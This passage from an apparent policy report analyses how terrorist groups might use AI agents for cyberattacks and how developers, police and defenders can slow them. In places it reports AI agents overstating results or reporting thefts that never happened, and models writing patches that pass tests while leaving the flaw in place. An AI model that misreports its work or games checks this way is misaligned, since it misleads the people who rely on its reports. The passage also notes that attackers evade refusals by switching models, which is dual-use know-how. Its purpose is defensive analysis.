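The largest groups can easily pay for AI. The UN monitoring team cites reports that JNIM, al-Qaeda's branch in the Sahel, received a single ransom of about $50 million. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 cost $46. At that price, the ransom would pay for more than a million attempts.

Turning the money into computing power is harder. A group with cash in a remote camp needs someone who can rent a server or buy suitable hardware without attracting attention. Large open-weight models need several expensive graphics processors and steady electricity. Boko Haram's factions avoided this problem by using commercial accounts, and contacts outside Nigeria helped them manage some of these. The monitoring team also found that terrorist groups were using commercial satellite services for cheap, fast and relatively secure communications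 in remote areas.

Money and computing power are already minor barriers for a large group with contacts abroad, and more efficient models would lower them further. These barriers are higher for a cell in hiding, although its members could use stolen API keys if they knew how to get them.

### Trust

A public appeal for computer experts may attract informers and undercover officers as well as sympathisers, and the group may have no one who can judge whether an applicant is skilled. AI agents reduce the number of outsiders a group needs, so the difficulty of trusting recruits may be the barrier that better agents lower most.

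However, the remaining operator becomes more important, because leaders depend on that person's honesty if he or she alone controls the agent, holds the passwords and reads the stolen files. Boko Haram dealt with this partly by placing its AI units inside the chain of command. Judging by its public statements, al-Qaeda has no comparable control over the Cyber Jihad Movement, and it may know little about the people using that name.

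Byman and Subrahmanian point out that a state might hesitate to give an advanced AI system to a terrorist organisation it sponsors, because the group could develop abilities the state did not expect. A group that can download a good model needs a sponsor less, which would weaken the sponsor's control over it. A state could still offer other help, such as access to a network its spies have already entered.

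### Target knowledge

The kill lists contained many names, but the people who compiled them often knew little about those they named. An AI agent could check thousands of entries against public information and remove people who had moved or left the army. It could also find out which companies supply a ministry or which software a hospital uses. Better agents would make a group's choice of public targets much more accurate.

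AI hacking tools would help less with things that nobody has put online, such as how a particular power station works. Insurgents have an advantage here because they live among the people they are fighting over. A sympathiser who works at the local water company can describe its equipment, and a model can help interpret the description. The combination could be more dangerous than either alone, and the sympathiser would not need to know anything about hacking.

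### Usable results

If a cyberattack disrupts a town's water supply, residents may blame old pipes or a foreign government, so a terrorist group that wants credit has to prove its claim before anyone else makes one. An AI agent could save records from the victim's network as proof, but it could do little about rivals who make false claims or governments that refuse to confirm what happened.

Insurgents need information early enough to act on it. Boko Haram's AI units already turn models' answers into advice for commanders, and they could probably do the same with stolen messages. A model can compare thousands of messages and find contradictions, but confirming a report of a convoy may require someone to watch the road.

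Agents also have to report their results accurately. Claude overstated what it had achieved in the Chinese espionage campaign, and ARTEX's agents reported thefts that had not happened. An experienced hacker can test such claims, but a group that relies on an agent because it has no hacker may believe them. More reliable agents would remove much of this problem, but the group would still have to decide what to do with the files it stole.

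## Where the spread can be slowed and attacks stopped

A group that attacks with AI needs a model, software to run it, servers and a target with a weakness. Developers, police and defenders can each interfere with some of these. Most of these measures only delay attackers, so their value depends on how defenders use the extra time.

### Refusals and account bans

The developer of a closed model can train the model to refuse harmful requests. The developer can also run classifiers, separate programs that check conversations for signs of misuse and block the ones they flag. These safeguards hindered many of the criminals who post on underground forums and slowed participants in RAND's trial somewhat.

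Refusals work best against people who have no other model to use. An ARTEX operator blocked by Opus 5.5 connected a more permissive model and carried on. Refusals also obstruct honest users, because a company testing its own network asks many of the questions an intruder would. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work, and the company is still trying to make them block fewer harmless coding requests.

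Anthropic analysed 832 banned accounts from the year to March 2026, about 16 a week, and used what it learned to update its classifiers. Nobody outside the company can tell how many attackers it missed.

Account bans often come late. In 2025, Anthropic banned a Chinese espionage group only after it had broken into several organisations. But the company also alerted the authorities and industry partners and improved its detection, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' summary of the case, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. A late ban can therefore still protect the next target, but it does little against someone with a supply of stolen API keys, who can continue on another victim's account.

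### Anthropic's pause on new releases

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones. He said the classifiers that detect misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause lasts until the classifiers improve and has delayed some launches. Its aim is to keep safety measures in step with development, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

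Some coverage confused the pause with another decision in the same essay. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first major stage of training, for its next model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, explains that this delay affects an unreleased generation of models and that customers can still use current models.

The pause keeps new models away from anyone using an ordinary account, including a stolen one. It doesn't affect models already on sale, and the FBI found that ARTEX's users mostly chose cheap DeepSeek models anyway. It probably matters most for attacks that those models cannot complete, such as a long intrusion into a well-defended network.

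Amodei does not expect Anthropic to slow the spread alone. He hopes its example will put pressure on competitors, and he wants the American government to require testing and block models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. The American rules he proposes have a similar weakness, because they could not stop a company in China from publishing a model.

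### Vetted access

Security professionals need the abilities that Anthropic blocks for other users. In October 2026 the company expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which gives them its strongest models with fewer safeguards once they have shown who they are and what they do. *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes the participants as vetted professionals. The program has three levels of access: Defense, Red Team and Specialized (Blanco, *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso*, 2026). In return, participants accept closer monitoring of their work (LeMagIT, *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

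The monitoring matters because vetting checks people only when they apply. An approved company may later hire a dishonest tester or have its login stolen. Vetting may also exclude some of the defenders who most need help, since a small utility with no security staff may have nobody to apply.

Critics also doubt how much one company can achieve by restricting its own model. In June 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier rejected the common belief that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). If he is right, an attacker without Mythos could find flaws with another model. But Mythos Preview stood out in AISI's intrusion tests, which measured a different ability. Restricting it probably gave defenders more time against complete intrusions than against the discovery of single flaws.

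### Whether to release open weights

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about half a year, which limits how long any one developer can slow the spread by restricting access to its own model. Suppose a company finishes a powerful model in January and gives it only to vetted defenders. If the usual lag holds, anyone can download a comparable model in July, even if the company never releases its own. If a competitor starts selling an equally good model in March, the restriction loses most of its value then. The defenders get a head start of two to six months.

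The developer of an open-weight model has to limit misuse before publishing it, because users can then defeat the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. The developer could test the model for hacking ability first, give defenders access a few months before everyone else, or keep the most capable version closed. Each option leaves the developer with fewer users, and a competitor may publish a similar model anyway.

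Open models have benefits for defenders beyond privacy and research. If a closed model refuses a tester's legitimate request, the tester can use an open one. Defenders outside the vetted programs can use an open model without persuading a foreign company that they deserve access, and they keep the model if that company changes its prices or rules. Attackers already have copies of today's open models and would still have them if defenders lost access.

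The disagreement over open release is mostly about whether attackers or defenders would make better use of the next model. An attacker can exploit a newly found flaw the same day, while a defender has to fix it and get the fix installed. Open release therefore mainly helps skilled defenders who cannot get vetted access. It does little for organisations that would never run a security model, though they face the same attackers.

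### Removing tools and seizing servers

Withdrawing a published tool does little once people have copied it. ARTEX spread faster after its developer took it down than before. ThreatRoundup mentions that a group called Vapor Panda used it in an October campaign against more than 200 organisations. Removal works better against software that depends on its maker's servers, such as DDoSia, whose volunteers need a fresh list of targets from NoName057(16). ARTEX's users run everything themselves, so they lose only the original developer's future improvements.

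Police can also target the services that attackers share. The FBI's 2026 cyber strategy describes criminals as part of a professional network of developers, affiliates and service providers. Shutting down one service can disrupt many customers, as when police closed the DDoS service Webstresser. But the effect may not last. NoName057(16) recovered within a year of the police operation against it. Police also have fewer suppliers to target when a small group runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

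Police can help victims too, if they hear about the attack. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, cites an IBM report in which victims who involved the police contained a breach 16 days sooner on average and saved about $1 million. Some of that difference may arise because victims who call the police are better organised in other ways. Only 40 per cent of ransomware victims called the police in 2025, down from 53 per cent the year before. The FBI also has a procedure for recovering stolen money, though it does not help victims such as a ministry that has lost documents. It covers only international transfers of $50,000 or more, and only within 72 hours of the transfer.

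### Automatic containment

Some intruders using AI agents have gained administrator-level control in under three hours. If such an attack starts at one in the morning, an employee who reads the alerts at eight sees them at least four hours after the intruders took control. The FBI's December notice therefore advises organisations to automatically cancel stolen credentials and disconnect affected computers from the network. Constantin reports that staff would review these actions afterwards.

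A rule might trigger when an employee's account signs in from an unfamiliar place and begins scanning the network. Software would then cancel the password, end the session and isolate the computer within seconds. If the employee was only travelling, staff would restore the account in the morning.

How well this works depends on the number of false alarms. Suppose 2,000 employees each sign in five times a day, for a total of 10,000 sign-ins. A rule that wrongly blocks one sign-in in 10,000 would block about one a day, which most organisations could tolerate. If it wrongly blocked one in 100, it would block about 100 a day, and someone would soon switch it off.

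Automation works best for steps that staff can easily undo. The FBI wants a person to approve payments because the money may not be recoverable. Water utilities also have to be careful, because isolating the wrong controller could stop a pump. They could instead cut the remote connection and leave the controller running. Attackers might also trigger automatic containment on purpose. A hacktivist who wants to disrupt an office could imitate a break-in from many accounts so that the defences lock everybody out.

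Detection rules have to be based on behaviour, because attackers can easily change names and addresses. The FBI warned that attackers may relabel their traffic with reassuring words such as "authorized". It also listed 102 internet addresses linked to the attacks, but cloud companies reassign such addresses, so a blocked address may soon belong to a legitimate user. The creation of several accounts within seconds is a more durable sign of an AI agent.

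The FBI also recommends replacing permanent machine credentials (the keys programs use to identify themselves to each other) with short-lived ones. LiteLLM's leaked key worked for about five months. If it had expired after an hour, the thief would have had to find it within that hour.

No published trial shows how many AI-assisted attacks are stopped by automatic containment. The indirect evidence is encouraging, since Mythos Preview struggled against active defenders, and OpenAI's models broke into Zero Energy when nobody was responding to alerts.

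### Finding flaws and fixing them

Project Glasswing began in April 2026 and gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic also used its models to search for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and use. By 2 November, they had found 37,966 possible flaws.

After a possible flaw is found in a program, someone has to confirm that it is real and report it to the program's maintainers, who are often volunteers. The maintainers then have to write a fix, and users are not protected until they install it. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for most of these stages on a dashboard. The May figures below come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

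| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers had fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed (calculated) | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not fixed (calculated) | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled in just over five months, but the number still waiting for one tripled.

A critical review by the security company VulnCheck is more pessimistic. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck found 217 flaws listed as fixed in Anthropic's ledger and 4,866 more listed as reported to maintainers. The ledger had shown 202 fixes in early September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). In two months, the ledger gained 15 fixes while Anthropic's models found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws.

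KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why 217 and 629 can both be correct. Anthropic counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, but only 217 of those are marked "fixed" in the ledger, so roughly 400 of the 4,866 flaws probably had a fix already. KIberblick adds that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, and that the ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft found and repaired in their own products. Even by Anthropic's higher count, seven in eight reported flaws had no fix.

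Human review is the bottleneck in getting software flaws fixed. When Anthropic published *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* in October 2026, it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and manually reviewed about 6,000. It then offered maintainers a free scanner and sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to those who wanted them. This speeds up reporting but leaves the checking to the maintainers.

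Checking reported flaws can take a lot of work and achieve little. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the flaws they reviewed, but reviewed only 17 per cent of the total. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, had assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports by early November. He found that 19 were not security flaws and rated the other six low-severity. KIberblick, which runs a much smaller scanning project, checks every flaw before reporting it and says maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of its 120 reports. KIberblick has an interest in that comparison, but maintainers plausibly deal faster with reports they can trust.

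Writing the fixes still requires skilled people, even with AI. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested how well ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could repair six serious and complex flaws. A repair counted as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Few repairs passed. The models often blocked only some of the routes an attacker could take, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. The test did not include simple flaws, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released better models.

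Slow repair may have done less harm so far than one would expect from these numbers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found known attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. But attackers do not announce every flaw they use, and those with good models may find flaws that Anthropic has reported privately and nobody has fixed. When it introduced its Cyber Mission, a programme to support defenders, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

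### Small organisations

Users also have to install a fix before it protects them. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19 per cent had trained any staff in security during the previous year.

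Murphy and Stone call organisations like these "trailing-edge". They argue that neglecting security used to be a fairly sensible gamble because skilled attackers were scarce and had more profitable victims to pursue. AI makes each additional attack so cheap that small victims become worth attacking. It also shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use, so an organisation that finally matched today's best defenders would by then be too slow.

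Their argument builds on work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that extra investment by both sides first favours attackers and later favours defenders. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and each side finds its share independently of the other. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has not fixed:

Usable flaws = 100 × share the attacker finds × (1 − share the defender fixes)

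| Share the attacker finds | Usable flaws if the defender fixes the same share | Usable flaws if the defender still fixes 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 45 |
| 90% | 9 | 81 |

A company that keeps pace goes through a dangerous period and then returns to where it started, and beyond 90 per cent it would be safer than before. If it stands still, it ends up with nine times as many usable flaws as it started with. One flaw may be enough for an attacker targeting that specific company, but the difference matters a great deal to attackers looking for the easiest victim.

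In Murray and colleagues' model, AI likewise added ransomware attackers against small companies but hardly any against large ones. Murphy and Stone were thinking mainly of attackers who want money. A political group may also choose a small target for publicity, since an attack on a village waterworks can make headlines even if there is little to steal.

American water systems, for example, are hard to protect. About 45,000 of them serve 3,300 people or fewer, and about 80 per cent of all systems lack even basic cyber hygiene, according to *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026). Many small systems fall outside the Environmental Protection Agency's authority. In 2023 the agency tried to extend existing rules to cybersecurity, but it withdrew the attempt after industry opposition and legal challenges.

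A bill in the Senate would set security standards for the water sector and provide $600 million a year. If the government divided this equally among the country's 150,000 or so water and wastewater systems, each would get about $4,000 a year, which would not pay for a part-time specialist. Through its Cyber Mission, Anthropic offers infrastructure defenders its models and visits from its engineers, but a hundred engineers who each helped one small water system a week, 50 weeks a year, would need nine years to reach all 45,000 small systems.

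Small organisations can get more protection from defences that someone else runs. Murphy and Stone note that large technology companies' security spending also protects some of their customers, so a town that moves its email to a large provider gets that provider's updates and monitoring. The town is also exposed if the provider has security problems, as ConnectWise's customers were.

### Attribution

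Arrests, sanctions and retaliation require a government to know who attacked. Murphy and Stone write that investigators have identified many attackers largely by human habits, such as how they design exploits, which malware they reuse and where they work from. An AI agent may obscure the habits of exploit design and malware reuse, because thousands of people can use the same framework and models. Anthropic now considers orchestration, the coordination of many steps and agents, a better sign of a dangerous attacker than technical skill. This helps defenders decide which cases are urgent, but not whether a government is behind an attack.

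AI agents can leave evidence that human hackers do not, in conversations stored by the model's developer or in an agent framework's exposed database. An attacker can avoid both by running an open-weight model on a private network. It can also be hard to tell whether an agent took part in an attack. According to ThreatRoundup, Switzerland's cybersecurity agency had confirmed only five attacks involving agents by early December.

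### Civilians who direct agents in a war

In an armed conflict, an attacker's identity can determine whom an army may lawfully kill. The law protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. This affects large groups such as the IT Army of Ukraine, which posts targets for volunteers to attack and gained about 300,000 subscribers within weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion.

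Guidance that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published in 2009 sets three conditions, and a civilian's act must meet all of them:

- It is likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction among people and things that the law protects.
- It causes that harm directly.
- Its purpose is to support one side in the conflict or to hurt the other.

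Many hacktivist attacks would probably fail the first condition, since taking an online pharmacy offline for an hour, for example, is not a military loss. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, assume that an attack meets the first and third conditions and ask how AI affects the second. An act causes harm directly if the harm follows in one causal step, or if the act is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that causes the harm. A crew member who guides a drone to its target meets the second of these tests, but someone who pays for or designs weapons does not, however necessary that work may be.

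| What a volunteer does | Direct cause of the harm? |
|---|---|
| Drafts a DDoS program with a model's help and launches the attack | Yes |
| Reviews and approves each step that an AI agent proposes | Yes |
| Gives a team of agents a broad goal and leaves them to pursue it | Not under the present test |

In the third case, the volunteer stops taking part before the agents make the decisions that lead to the harm. More than one causal step separates the volunteer's actions from the harm, and no other person carries out the later steps. The guidance would then treat the volunteer like a weapons designer, who keeps legal protection. Saito and colleagues think this goes against the rule's purpose, because the enemy could be barred from attacking the volunteer who does the most harm.

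One objection is that the law already deals with delayed and unpredictable weapons. A civilian who lays a mine takes a direct part in hostilities without knowing who will step on it or when. Saito and colleagues answer that the person who lays a mine has already made the decisions that matter, whereas an agent with a broad goal makes such decisions itself. This answer is convincing when the agent is told to damage the enemy's war effort, but much less so when it is told to disable a particular radar station tonight, because it then chooses only the method.

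Saito and colleagues therefore propose classifying these operations on a five-level scale by how much the person decided at the start. They found that no existing technical tool for AI governance records this. ARTEX does store its operators' objectives, so an investigator who seized the database could read them later, but a commander deciding whether to strike would rarely have them.

The time limit is just as hard to apply. If the volunteer's participation ends when the agents start work, the volunteer regains protection from attack while the agents are still attacking. If it lasts as long as the agents run, the enemy could lawfully attack a person who started them a week ago and has had nothing to do with them since.

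A volunteer who keeps this protection may still face prosecution for the hacking under ordinary criminal law. In 2023 the ICRC published eight rules for civilian hackers in wartime, but nobody has the power to enforce them.
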